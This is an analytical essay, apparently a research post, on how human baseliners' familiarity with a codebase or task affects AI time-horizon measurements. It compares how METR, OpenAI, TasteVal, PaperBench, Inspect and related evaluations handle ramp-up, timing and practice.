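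The agents also had only one attempt. A human contributor who gets the conventions wrong receives comments from a maintainer and tries again, which is one of the main ways newcomers learn a project. METR expects that better prompts or such feedback would fix many of the problems, and it doesn't regard the gap as a fixed limit on the models' abilities. Later models may also do better.

METR's August 2025 study used issues from repositories in its randomised trial, where experienced open-source developers were slower when they used AI tools in early 2025. METR thinks its reviews make that slowdown a little less surprising, because developers have to repair code that passes the tests but doesn't meet the project's standards. The developers knew their projects well enough to tell the AI whatever it needed to know, but explaining takes time, and people who already know where to make a change have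 less to gain from help. That fits the slowdown, but the trial included only experienced developers, so it can't show that familiarity was the cause. To test that, METR would have had to give newcomers the same tools on the same repositories.

### Instructions, notes and memory

Agents may not read a document even when they have access to it. In one METR task, agents had to work with an unfamiliar programming interface, and the instructions mentioned a local file that explained it. Kwa and colleagues found that even successful agents usually started by guessing the commands and read the file only after getting an error. In another task, agents tried one text encoding after another and never ran the standard command that would have identified the right one. An agent that behaves like this wouldn't benefit from access to a project's chat history unless the scaffold added the relevant parts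 to the model's context.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied newer agents on the six-day research projects described earlier, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* For each of two unpublished papers, they gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the paper's central question, $3,000 of model usage and money for GPUs, then asked the paper's authors to review what the agent wrote. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a tabular model no longer resemble the data it was designed for. The reviewers gave the agent's papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

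The agents had written rules but did not follow them. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit. Each agent had one paid credit for an AI reviewing service, but only one agent used it. After seeing agents in pilot runs settle on an approach too soon, Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a second agent judged that they had explored enough. The agent on the personas paper planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after 5.

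Better instructions did not help much. Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 the full logs of the pilot runs and asked it to revise the scaffold to prevent the same failures. The model made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none of the changes seemed to address the underlying problems.

They also repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, and put nearly all the instructions in one file that the agent read on every turn. Many software projects now keep such a file for agents. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and handed in a paper with badly formatted figures and no appendices. It did find a real dataset, whereas the earlier agents had relied mostly on artificial ones. Rereading the instructions was not enough to make the agent follow them, but this run can't show how much the file helped, because the model, the scaffold and the file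 all changed at once.

A software fault in the Opus 4.8 runs provides some accidental evidence about memory. It occasionally crashed the agent's session, and the researchers had the scaffold restart it with a short summary and a pointer to its project files. This happened 14 times on one project and 5 times on the other. With each restart, the agent lost some of what it had learned, as if someone else had taken over from written notes. Kirgis and colleagues saw no difference in quality between the two papers and doubt that the restarts mattered. The paper with 14 restarts did get the lower grade, but the questions and reviewers were different, so we can't tell from two papers whether the restarts had an effect.

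They also cite an experiment at the research organisation Epoch AI in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a complex board game and could keep notes on what they had learned. None had improved after 30 games, whereas a person would presumably have learned something. If agents learn as little from notes about a codebase, then storing a project's history for them will help them less than Albanie expects. However, a codebase is very different from a game, because a note about it can be as simple as the location of a file.

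### Was context what the research agents lacked?

In both papers, the researchers had worked on their questions for months. They gave the agents no hints about which approaches were promising, so the agents lacked each project's history.

But the authors also lacked this context when they started. Both said the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches. The agents then dropped those ideas after small, weak experiments and did not find better ones. On the second paper, the agent tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left, then argued that no good method existed. In this case, the insiders' knowledge came largely from doing the research, so an agent that started with it would already have had part of the answer.

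The AI reviewers also gave the agents many of the objections that the authors later made, such as hand-picked examples and conclusions that went beyond the evidence. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, and both ended with more than half of their model budget unspent. More information about what was wrong would not obviously have changed this. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to poor judgment and a lack of creative problem-solving, although some of their co-authors prefer other explanations, such as getting locked into an early belief.

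Context may still have played some part. Researchers pick up background knowledge from supervisors and rejected submissions, such as how strong the evidence for a conference paper has to be. The agents' papers cited 16 and 36 works, compared with 52 and 69 in the authors' own.

Other features of the study could also have lowered the grades. The agents had six days, much less than the original researchers, whose experiments also used far more GPU time. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, because the agents didn't use the time they had. They also disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without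 limit.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

The best evidence from everyday research comes from OpenAI, which has published how often its agents complete tasks from its own researchers. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, pointed out that the agents succeeded without help 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their 80% time horizon was roughly 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, whereas METR had estimated three hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's own tasks.

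A 15-minute job inside a company can resemble METR's issue 11, which was trivial for someone who knew the project and almost impossible for an agent that didn't. So one would expect the gap if the agents lacked context. Naam explains it more broadly, arguing that real research is messier than benchmarks, and he warns that the two sets of tasks differ.

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave newer success rates for longer tasks. The last two columns of the table come from fitting METR's formula to the two success rates in each row, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths.

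| Month | 2–4 hour tasks | 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | about 50 min | about 13 min |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | about 2 h 15 min | about 16 min |

Two success rates are very little data for fitting a curve, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the tasks used to estimate them. Still, Naam also gets about 16 minutes for OpenAI in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, after allowing for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. If the curve is roughly right, the agents got much better at long tasks between March and October but remained almost as unreliable on short ones.

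Missing context could produce this pattern. A more capable model solves more of the hard problems, but it still needs to be told which of two datasets the researcher meant. Vague requests and broken tools would have the same effect, though. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate.

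Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve finished models. An agent can judge a training run largely from its logs and general knowledge of what a healthy run looks like. To launch one, it has to know the company's cluster and settings, and serving code presumably connects to much other internal software. This order fits the idea that agents do worse where they need to know more about the project, but the jobs may also have differed in length and in how easily the agent could check its own work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists weak research judgment, poor software quality and poor planning of experiments among the remaining problems,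 none of which is simply a lack of information.

Researchers seldom give agents the decisions that depend most on a project's priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that high-level planning remained rare in OpenAI's data up to August, even as agents took on longer and more complex tasks. The published success rates therefore mostly describe work whose direction a person had already set.

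OpenAI's researchers find agents useful despite any project context they lack. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model. An engineer new to the team would also need time to learn the project.

OpenAI's figures and METR's differ partly because they base task lengths on different people's working times. Naam says that METR's times are those of a generally skilled programmer and that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. In his November comparison, the 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as a similar figure from Google of about nine minutes. If experts were ten times as fast, these ratios would fall to about 3 and 4.

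Ten is an upper estimate. If a newcomer loses a fixed 80 minutes, a 16-minute job at OpenAI would take 96 minutes, six times as long, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to about 5.5. The remaining gap reflects any context the agents lacked, the messiness of real research, and errors in extrapolating these horizons, which METR had not measured directly.

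## How do evaluations handle set-up, warm-up and practice?

Participants can't learn a project as well as an insider in an afternoon, but evaluators can partly control how much this matters. They can write tasks that need little background, leave reading time out of the time limit, help with machine set-up, or pay participants to prepare. Most evaluations do one or two of these, but few pay for preparation, and nobody seems to have measured how much any of them changes the human results.

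### Writing tasks that need little background

METR relies mainly on low-context tasks. Kwa and colleagues had someone complete every task at least once to check that the instructions were sufficient. They left these trial runs out of the human baselines because METR's own staff did many of them and other runs followed different rules.

A trial run shows that a task is possible, but not how quickly an outsider can become familiar with it. An employee may fill a gap in the instructions without noticing, because she knows what her colleague meant. The researchers also had to estimate the lengths of 21 HCAST tasks themselves, based partly on trial runs and partly on the times for similar tasks. If a staff member did the trial run, the estimate may be closer to an insider's time than to a newcomer's.

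Low-context design reduces what people have to learn, but on HCAST the clock still runs while they learn the rest.

### When the clock runs

METR timed its suite of single-step tasks, SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), more strictly. In one task, people choose which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Such questions take seconds to answer, and METR's usual set-up adds seconds to tens of seconds to every recorded time. Kwa and colleagues therefore started the clock only after the general instructions and stopped it as soon as the person chose an answer. People got only one choice on multiple-choice tasks, to discourage guessing. When they had to fill in a missing word or number, they could keep trying until they got it right or skip the question.

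METR's employees did the SWAA tasks, so their times include almost no ramp-up. The HCAST times include all of it, yet METR puts both suites on a single scale of human time.

The SWAA clock would also help with short HCAST tasks, where reading the instructions and submission rules can take up most of the time, though it would still count any reading about the particular problem. On an eight-hour task, five minutes of general instructions are only about 1% of the time. Learning the code takes longer, and an evaluator can't easily exclude that time, because someone who reads a slow training script with the clock stopped can also work out how to speed it up.

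In Inspect, software from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) for running AI evaluations, the baseliner starts and pauses the clock herself. UK AISI's guide to this feature, *Human Agent*, also lists commands for showing the instructions, writing notes and submitting an answer. The baseliner works in the same container (an isolated software environment) as the agents, and the same program scores her answer. Her working directory also contains the instructions as a text file.

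The pause command keeps lunch and phone calls out of the recorded time, but a participant could also pause the clock and keep reading. Inspect records terminal sessions by default, so a reviewer could see whether she ran commands during a pause. The recording would probably not show her reading a file in a separate editor.

*Think Fast* (2026) estimates time horizons for AI models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. It also tries to leave idle time out of its human times, which it collected through a web app, by averaging the "active time" of correct attempts at each problem.

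PaperBench and TasteVal have longer tasks and count time in nearly opposite ways. PaperBench's timesheets include time when experiments run unattended, while TasteVal counts time against its 40-hour budget only when the GPU is busy. Thinking about the next experiment while the GPU is idle uses none of that budget, although the 120-hour wall-clock limit still applies.

Suppose a participant reads for three hours and then runs experiments for five. PaperBench would record eight hours if she entered the reading on her timesheet. TasteVal would record five hours of computation. Inspect could record anything from five to eight hours, depending on when she paused the clock.

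Jaffe and Sherburn chose this clock because they want to measure how efficiently people and AI models use computing power. Their main statistic divides the GPU time the best expert needs to reach a given score by the GPU time the model needs. Slow reading can't affect this ratio unless the expert reaches the 120-hour limit, but running experiments to learn about the problem does. In the strongest human runs, the experts used their first experiment to find out how much the score varied between repeated training runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Someone who had already worked on the problem would know the variation and could save that GPU time. So even TasteVal includes some ramp-up, measured in GPU time.

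### Help with the machine and the rules

Starace and colleagues give AI agents the passwords and keys for online services because PaperBench isn't meant to test whether they can get an account. The extra instructions for setting up a virtual machine similarly help people with a step that isn't being tested. The technical test for applicants also covered git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, so participants shouldn't have had to learn it during their attempts. Because of a shortage, people got a faster GPU than planned for four of the twelve attempts, which may have saved them some time.

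PaperBench also reduces ramp-up by assigning people to the papers they feel most confident about replicating. They probably know the field, and some may have read the paper before. They could not consult the original authors' code, but they may have started with much of the background that a random ML graduate would have to acquire. That makes the human baseline stronger and harder to interpret, since confidence is a loose measure of prior knowledge and a participant who reports it may have worked on the same method for years or may simply be a more confident person.

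*AppSci-Bench* lets participants run a conformance test, which checks that the evaluation software can use what they have built. A similar check would have been useful in PaperBench, where participants can lose every point for running the code and matching results if a script is missing. Participants in *AppSci-Bench* can also ask a simulated business user what the software should do, which can give them some of the missing background. They may not look at the benchmark's own repository, because it might reveal the answers.

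Evaluators often put some of a task's instructions in the scaffold's prompt, where an agent sees them but a person doesn't. In Inspect's guide, UK AISI therefore requires the task description to be complete before anyone uses it for a human baseline, and warns that many existing tasks' descriptions may not be. Its example is Intercode CTF, a set of computer-security exercises whose instructions had to be moved into the task description. Otherwise, a baseliner would have lost time working out something the agent had been told.

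### Who gets to practise?

Of these evaluations, only TasteVal describes paying people to prepare. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each expert for 4–16 hours of research on their task's field, and asked for a short literature review at the end. The experts saw only a high-level summary of the problem during this time, and started the task itself afterwards.

The literature review gives experts a reason to do the reading and lets the evaluators check whether they did it. The review covers only the field. The experts have no codebase to learn, but they still have to learn how to describe experiments to the AI model that writes the code. Jaffe and Sherburn had no group of experts who skipped the reading, so we can't tell from the results how much it helped. It may not have helped much, because the 120-hour limit already leaves experts at least 80 hours when the GPU can be idle and they can read. The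 preparation adds 3–13% to the wall-clock budget.

A more common form of practice is to attempt a similar task under the same rules. None of the evaluations above describes this for its baseliners. An evaluator using Inspect could easily add it by setting one task aside for practice, since the command that starts a human baseline works with any suitable task.

Agents, or at least the software around them, often get something like practice. METR's engineers developed their scaffolds on a separate set of tasks and spent two to three working weeks on each of two models, o1 and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On SWAA, the models saw a prompt with worked examples. Kwa and colleagues developed that prompt on other tasks, so it didn't give away the answers, but it showed the models what an answer should look like. This removes the kind of mistakes that a tutorial removes for humans.

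ML-Master 2.0, the agent in *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026), had a more literal warm-up. Before testing it on MLE-Bench, a set of 75 tasks from the ML competition website Kaggle, its developers gave it material from 407 other Kaggle competitions to build up its experience. This may be fair, because MLE-Bench compares agents with people who entered the competitions on Kaggle, many of whom had presumably entered others before. The same warm-up would be harder to justify if the human baseliners were new to the format.

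| Evaluation | What the baseliner gets beforehand | When the clock runs | What remains uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST | A prepared environment | Throughout, including reading the instructions | How many METR tasks she has done before |
| RE-Bench | A prepared environment | For a fixed eight hours | How much of the eight hours goes on learning the code |
| SWAA | General instructions | From the question to the answer | What METR's staff already know about such questions |
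| SWE-bench Verified | A few hours with the codebase, in the annotators' imagination | Never, since annotators estimated the times | Whether a real engineer would learn enough in a few hours |
| Inspect's human agent | Instructions and commands in the container | Whenever she has not paused it | Reading during pauses |
| PaperBench | A paper she feels confident about and help with the virtual machine | During the hours on her timesheet, including unattended runs | What she knew about the paper, and how accurately she reports her hours |
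| TasteVal | 4–16 paid hours of reading | While the GPU is busy, within 120 wall-clock hours | Experiments she runs to get to know the problem |
| *AppSci-Bench* | No preparation described, but a conformance test during the work | Up to a soft limit of four hours | How well she knows the kind of software she has to build |
| *Think Fast* | No preparation described | During active time | What she learns from one problem to the next |

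SWE-bench Verified differs from the other evaluations because its annotators assumed a few hours of familiarization with the repository that nobody actually had. To make that assumption true, an evaluator would have to give people the repository for a few hours before timing them on an issue.

### What practice can spoil

People who know the issue while they explore the repository may solve it before the clock starts, so the evaluator has to withhold it, as Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the details of their problems. They also wanted tasks with no solution online and no similar solution that would score well with little change. An expert is therefore unlikely to find the answer in the literature. The risk of finding the answer is higher with a public codebase, because the project's history may contain the fix.

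Preparation also costs money. Jaffe and Sherburn put an expert's time at $119 an hour, so 4–16 hours of reading would cost about $480–1,900 per person. That is moderate next to the average expert attempt, which cost $9,123, but it would be a large expense for short tasks. METR's baseliners took about three hours in total on the four short SWE-bench issues it timed. Three hours of familiarisation for each issue would have raised the total to about 15 hours.

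A long preparation period can change who takes part. Suppose six people would need 60, 60, 90, 90, 180 and 180 minutes for a task, and the two slowest lose patience during practice and drop out. The average time falls from 110 minutes to 75, even if the practice taught nobody anything, and the evaluator might conclude that practice cut the time by about a third. Paying people for the preparation should reduce this effect, but those with full-time jobs may still not have two extra days to spare. Reporting how many people dropped out, and when, would at least reveal the problem.

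People who do several tasks get practice even without a warm-up. METR drew its HCAST and RE-Bench baseliners from the same pool, so some of them may have known the platform well by the time they started an eight-hour task. Practice with the platform and the submission rules is useful, because baselines aren't meant to measure how long people take to learn them.

It is less desirable for human baseliners to learn about the problems themselves. The 97 HCAST tasks belong to 46 families of similar tasks, and one family includes making a three-by-three crossword and a five-by-five one. Someone who has just written a program for the small crossword can adapt it for the large one in much less time than a newcomer would need. METR's agents presumably start each task without memory of the previous one. METR gives large families less weight, but this doesn't correct human times that earlier practice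 has shortened.

*Think Fast* may be more affected by this. It collected 733 attempts from 31 participation records, or about 24 per record. Those records may represent fewer than 31 people, because the data come from two sources with no common way of identifying participants. This also makes it harder to check whether people got faster with practice.

Such learning may not matter much for METR's long-run trend. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the fastest baseline for each task, then only the slowest, and got largely the same results. An experienced baseliner would often be the fastest and a beginner the slowest, so an uneven mix of the two probably doesn't drive the trend. The check can't show how long tasks would take if every baseliner were new.

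### Remedies from software-engineering experiments

Researchers who test programming tools face the same problem, because participants have to learn a tool before anyone can measure whether it helps them. *AgentStepper* (2026) tested an interactive debugger for AI coding agents on 12 students and PhD candidates, divided into two groups with similar experience. Each person booked a one-hour session. The experimenter read everyone the same three-minute introduction to AI agents from a script, then explained the tools for three minutes. Participants then had three minutes to try the tools before the timed tasks began.

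This takes only nine minutes and gives everyone the same preparation, but that is 15% of the session, and the same share of an eight-hour baseline would be 72 minutes. Three minutes is also probably too short to become fluent with a debugger. An evaluator could instead let people practise until they pass a simple test, such as submitting a valid answer to a dummy task. Everyone would then know the format, but some would have had more practice than others.

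When people do several tasks, what they learn on earlier ones can make later ones look easier. The usual remedy is to counterbalance the order. Suppose tasks A and B would each take a newcomer 60 minutes, but whichever comes second takes 15 minutes less. If everyone starts with A, B looks 25% shorter. If half the people start with A and half with B, both tasks average 52.5 minutes and correctly appear equally long.

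Both averages are still 7.5 minutes below a newcomer's time. Counterbalancing makes tasks comparable with each other but doesn't remove the effect of learning, and METR needs the actual number of minutes for its time horizon. An evaluator who wants newcomer times should use only each person's first task in a family. Counterbalancing also assumes that doing A first helps people with B as much as doing B first helps them with A. That would be wrong for the crosswords if a program for the large one also solves the small one, but a program for the small one doesn't solve the large one.

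Timing comprehension separately is harder. *AgentStepper* separately timed participants on one task that tested whether they understood what an AI agent had done and two that required them to find a bug. An ML baseline could similarly start with a few questions about the code, such as where the program sets the learning rate or which file loads the data. The time the baseliner takes to answer them would roughly measure ramp-up. But the questions would also point her to parts of the code she might have overlooked, which could speed up the rest of the task.

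A less intrusive approach is to record when a participant first edits a file or launches a training run. Inspect's terminal recordings would probably show this for many tasks, and METR already has screen recordings. The first edit is a crude marker, because programmers often add a line that prints a value to see how the code works, and they keep reading after they start writing. Tracking software like that of Xia and colleagues would provide more detail, but evaluators would have to use it with insiders too.

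The most direct test would be to randomly assign people to practise on another task in the same format, on a different problem in the same codebase, or not at all. Comparing the first group with the third would show how much unfamiliarity with the format and the machine affects performance. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of unfamiliarity with the code, provided that the practice problem revealed nothing about the real one.

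This would take many people, because individual times vary so much. If they follow a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), METR's estimate that 80% fall within a factor of three of the true length corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.86 in the natural logarithm. The number of people needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

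n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.86² / (ln r)²

where r is the ratio between the two groups' times. A fivefold difference, like the smallest one on METR's internal issues, needs about five people per group. A 1.5-fold difference needs about 70. Letting the same people do several tasks, some with practice and some without, would reduce these numbers, because fast people would no longer count as evidence for whichever group they happened to be in. The evaluators would then have to counterbalance the order.

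### What reporting standards ask

An evaluator who can't run such an experiment can still report the conditions. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for how AI developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They think it would be relatively easy to extend to other areas, including AI self-improvement. The standard covers the quality of the report, not the quality of the test. For each item, a report can earn partial credit for meeting a minimum or full credit for giving more detail.

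Three items concern human baselines. The first requires a report to give the number of participants and their qualifications and, for full credit, to explain how the developer recruited them. The second requires the human results, with a measure of uncertainty for full credit, and any important differences between the human and AI tests. The third requires the time allowed and the resources people could use, such as internet access. For full credit on this item, the developer must also report what motivated the participants, how long they typically spent on a question, and anything else in the test environment that may have significantly affected their performance.

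None of these items covers whether participants had seen the material before, had practised or had done similar tests. A developer would probably have to report preparation that the evaluator provides, such as TasteVal's paid reading or PaperBench's extra set-up instructions, as a difference between the human and AI tests. But a developer could plausibly get full credit without mentioning what participants already know about a codebase, because that knowledge isn't a qualification in the usual sense or a feature of the test environment.

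The standard asks for much more detail about how developers prepare the AI model. They must list the prompting methods, tools and scaffolding, and to get full credit they must describe them in detail, including how they designed the prompts. In the invented example for this item, a team of six works for eight weeks and first tries out its methods on a sample of the questions. In the example for the human test, participants work for up to eight hours and receive pay and bonuses, and someone with technical difficulties gets an extra hour, but the example includes no trial questions.

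McCaslin and colleagues warn that a human baseline can come out too low if participants lack time, tools or incentives, which would make an AI model look more dangerous than it is. Lack of practice could have the same effect. They recommend a 2025 position paper on human baselines by Wei and colleagues for further guidance. They cite it on sample sizes, recruitment, time limits, incentives and adapting tests for human use, but not on familiarity with the material.

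Adding an item on familiarity to STREAM would help only if developers followed the standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading AI models from spring 2025 with STREAM and found noticeable gaps between industry practice and the criteria. It also suggested that developers could make easy improvements by copying each other's best practices. A few facts about familiarity would be enough: how many earlier tasks each participant had done on the platform, whether they had worked with the code before, what practice they got, and whether the clock ran while they read and set up the machine. Evaluators can get most of this from their own records and the rest by asking each participant one or two questions.

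## Is a newcomer or a project insider the right comparison?

Even if evaluators reported exactly how well each baseliner knew the code, readers would still have to decide whose time an agent should have to match. METR times newcomers and says so. Some critics think it should time insiders, and there is also a case for giving people and agents the same information, however much that is. People who hold these views disagree about some facts, such as how much of an insider's advantage remains on long tasks, but often they are asking different questions.

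### The case for newcomers

METR interprets its times as those of a new hire or a freelance contractor. It explains that an agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore cannot necessarily do eight hours of the daily work of a professional who has plenty of context.

METR uses these times anyway because the contractors and the agents start with equally little context. Both generally get the same instructions and tools, and the tasks are self-contained to keep the comparison fair.

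David Rein, who co-wrote METR's time-horizon paper, gave another reason in Filan's interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). METR wants to time the people who would naturally do such tasks, since timing random people would not be very useful. METR also wants to factor out expertise. AI models can already answer exam questions that very few people can, yet they fail at jobs that seem much easier. Rein would like to measure something closer to the number of actions a job takes, so he wants baseliners who already know the field.

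This reasoning supports using newcomers as the baseline on a self-contained task that a company might well give to a freelancer. On METR's internal issues, it supports using maintainers instead. They would naturally be the ones to fix an error in METR's data pipeline, and a newcomer's time would include learning things they already know. The case for newcomers therefore depends on how well METR keeps its tasks low-context.

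Newcomers are also easier to find. An evaluator can hire outsiders for almost any task, but if she wrote the task from scratch, she is the only insider, and she can't serve as the baseline because she already knows the answer.

### The case for insiders

*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* argues that Kwa and colleagues drew too weak a conclusion from their experiment. On the internal issues, the contractors' times predicted the agents' results better than the maintainers' times did. Kwa and colleagues inferred that time horizons may correspond better to the labour of a person with little context. According to the critique, they should have concluded that most of their research measures the wrong thing, because most software development depends on context. On this view, predicting when AI will automate programming jobs requires comparing agents with people who have that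 context.

Another objection in the critique is that METR's low-context tasks take the comparison further from real jobs. The preferred alternative is tasks with as much context as an average programming job, and baseliners who are familiar with that context.

*Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* estimates how much this matters for forecasts. It compares METR's baseliners to new hires on their first day and applies the 5- to 18-fold slowdown to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, which falls from 50 minutes of a newcomer's work to 3 to 10 minutes of an insider's. To forecast when agents will manage month-long tasks, the post allows a factor of 10 for context and a factor of 5 for raising the success rate from 50% to 80%. The combined factor of 50 equals 5.6 doublings, which take about 40 months at one doubling every seven months. Context accounts for about 23 of those months.

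A commenter replied that the context factor should shrink as tasks get longer. The commenter thinks that someone who first has to learn the background to a month-long job typically needs two months in total, not 5 to 18, though perhaps six in a particularly tricky field. Context would then add about one doubling, or seven months, to the forecast. The post's author agreed that the gap should narrow but wasn't sure that forecasters should simply discount it.

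Nobody in the exchange had measurements for long tasks. The commenter's figures are guesses, but the factor of 10 is also weak evidence because, like Albanie's, it comes from very short jobs. In the fixed-cost model, ramp-up takes 80 minutes, which would hardly matter over a month. The commenter instead puts it at a month or more, presumably because a longer job draws on more of the project.

The forecast could also count the same difficulty twice. The post suggests adding more time because real tasks are messier than METR's, but according to one of its footnotes, the context penalty may already include some of that messiness.

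The context factor matters now, even if it disappears on month-long jobs. The commenter expects missing context to make agents with horizons of 8 to 32 hours substantially less useful, and METR can reliably measure horizons only up to the middle of that range.

METR doesn't dispute how critics interpret its times. According to the conference organiser AI Engineer's summary of a talk by METR researcher Joel Becker, he named human context as one reason why benchmark results are hard to translate into workplace performance. He said that an expert seeing a task for the first time is a different baseline from someone who knows the work deeply. METR and its critics still disagree about whether it should be measuring something else.

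### Equal information

One could also argue that familiarity with a project doesn't matter much, as long as the person and the agent have the same amount of it. Both could start with none, as they do at METR, where an agent makes six independent attempts at each task. Or both could get the project's documents, such as design notes and past discussions. The second option is closer to real employment, since a company has no reason to keep useful documents from whoever is doing the job. It would also show whether agents improve as much with context as Albanie predicted.

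Giving an agent and a human baseliner the same documents doesn't prepare them equally, because the agent reads much faster. Counting reading time therefore favours the agent. If reading time isn't counted, the evaluator has to decide how many days of study to allow, and so how much of an insider the baseliner becomes.

Much of what insiders know isn't in any document, either. In Epoch AI's *Where Is My Ten Minute AGI*, the author goes through emails he received and asks why an AI model couldn't have written them. One followed up on a conversation about a project, which the model would have had no record of. Another concerned a possible job, and the model would have had no information about whether he was interested or when he was free. Giving a model access to a calendar is easy, but giving it the conversations would require someone to record them routinely, which raises problems of security,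 privacy and social norms.

A baseliner who has the documents still knows less than an insider. Their result would show how well someone like the engineer SWE-bench Verified's annotators imagined performs, who has spent a few hours with the codebase but hasn't worked on the team.

### What the comparison is for

A company deciding whether an agent can replace a contractor on a separate job should compare the agent with a newcomer, because the contractor would also have to learn the code and the company would pay for that time. Kwa and colleagues priced human work at $143.61 an hour, based on the average salary of a mid-level Google engineer. More than 80% of the agents' successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have cost for the same task.

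For work in a team's own repository, they use a different standard. They say an agent is competitive there only if it costs less than a maintainer who does the work herself, allowing for extras such as a reviewer's time. On issue 11, the request for comments in ten files, the contractor's 93 minutes would cost about $223 at their hourly rate and the maintainer's five minutes about $12. An agent at a tenth of the contractor's price would cost $22, nearly twice as much as the maintainer.

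Reviewing the agent's work costs time as well. METR's maintainers needed 3.5 minutes on average to grade a solution. Suppose a maintainer gives an agent a five-minute job, reviews the result and does the job herself if the agent has failed. With a success rate of p, she spends on average

3.5 + (1 − p) × 5 minutes

A maintainer who needs five minutes for issue 11 saves time by using the agent only if it succeeds more than 70% of the time. A contractor who needs 93 minutes for the job and 8 minutes for the review saves time if the agent succeeds more than 9% of the time. Easy issues were quicker to grade than average, so the maintainer's threshold is probably below 70%. But an agent that succeeds half the time could save the contractor a lot of work while adding a minute to the maintainer's.

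For tracking progress over time, consistency matters more than whether the baseline comes from newcomers or insiders. METR notes that other reasonable conventions for human times could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25, but that applying the same conventions throughout mattered most. Epoch AI puts more weight on the doubling time than on the current horizon. A constant slowdown for newcomers would not change the doubling time.

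However, newcomers become familiar with a codebase as they work on it. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* suggests that people may not have time to absorb much context on tasks of 1 to 64 minutes. On a month-long task they would, and by the last week they would be working almost as insiders. Even if METR kept hiring the same kind of people, its human baseline could therefore get faster as tasks got longer. The measured trend would then slow once horizons reached the lengths at which people learn on the job, even if agents kept improving at the same rate.

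### Spreading the cost of onboarding

A company that wants to replace a researcher in a team has to think about more than one task. Suppose a new hire needs 160 hours of onboarding and then 8 hours for each task. If she completes N tasks, the average cost per task is

8 + 160/N hours

Suppose a newcomer needs 160 hours to learn a codebase and then 8 hours for each task. Her average time per task, including onboarding, is 168 hours if she leaves after one task, 16 hours if she stays for twenty and 8.8 hours if she stays for two hundred. METR's baselines resemble the first case, though with far less to learn, while an employer is normally interested in the third.

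The corresponding onboarding effort for an agent depends on what it remembers. If it starts afresh on each run, a colleague might spend an hour briefing it every time. Alternatively, the team might spend 20 hours writing notes for it, then six minutes per task updating them. These numbers are invented, and the table's agent columns count only the time people spend informing the agent.

| Number of tasks | New hire, hours per task | Of which onboarding | Agent briefed afresh, hours per task | Agent with notes, hours per task |
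|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 168 | 160 | 1 | 20.1 |
| 20 | 16 | 8 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 8.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |

Onboarding the new hire takes by far the most time at first, but beyond 160 tasks it takes less time per task than the agent's one-hour briefing. The agent may still be the better choice, because a successful run saves eight hours of work. But when an insider could do the job in half an hour, briefing the agent takes longer than the job itself. This would help explain why people still write so many emails themselves, even though most take less than an hour.

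METR's trial, in which experienced developers were about 20% slower with AI tools, made Rein less confident about when long horizons would speed up AI research. He told Filan that people might be limited by how clearly they can specify tasks. If an agent starts each job afresh, someone has to specify the task again every time.

An agent can also learn about a project by reading the repository on every run, and this is affordable. Rein says METR has allowed agents about 8 million tokens (fragments of text) on its longer tasks, which he thinks costs at most a tenth as much as paying an expert. But the agent can't learn from the code what the team decided in conversation and never wrote down.

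A large advantage of notes over a trained employee is that any number of agents can share them. Ten new hires need 1,600 hours of onboarding in total, while ten agents can work from the same 20 hours of notes. The table's estimates depend on agents reading the notes and acting on them, but the agents in the six-day research study often ignored their written instructions. Six minutes of upkeep per task may also be far too little for a codebase that changes every day.

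### The one-month argument

Kwa and colleagues chose one month, or 167 working hours, as the horizon to forecast. They cite the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who argued that an AI system able to outperform most knowledgeable people given a month per task would also be better than people at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. Their other reason is that an agent with a horizon about as long as a new hire needs to become productive "could be capable of acquiring context like a human employee" and could then take on high-context tasks. If they are right, it will matter much less whether METR times newcomers or insiders, because such an agent could acquire an insider's context on its own.

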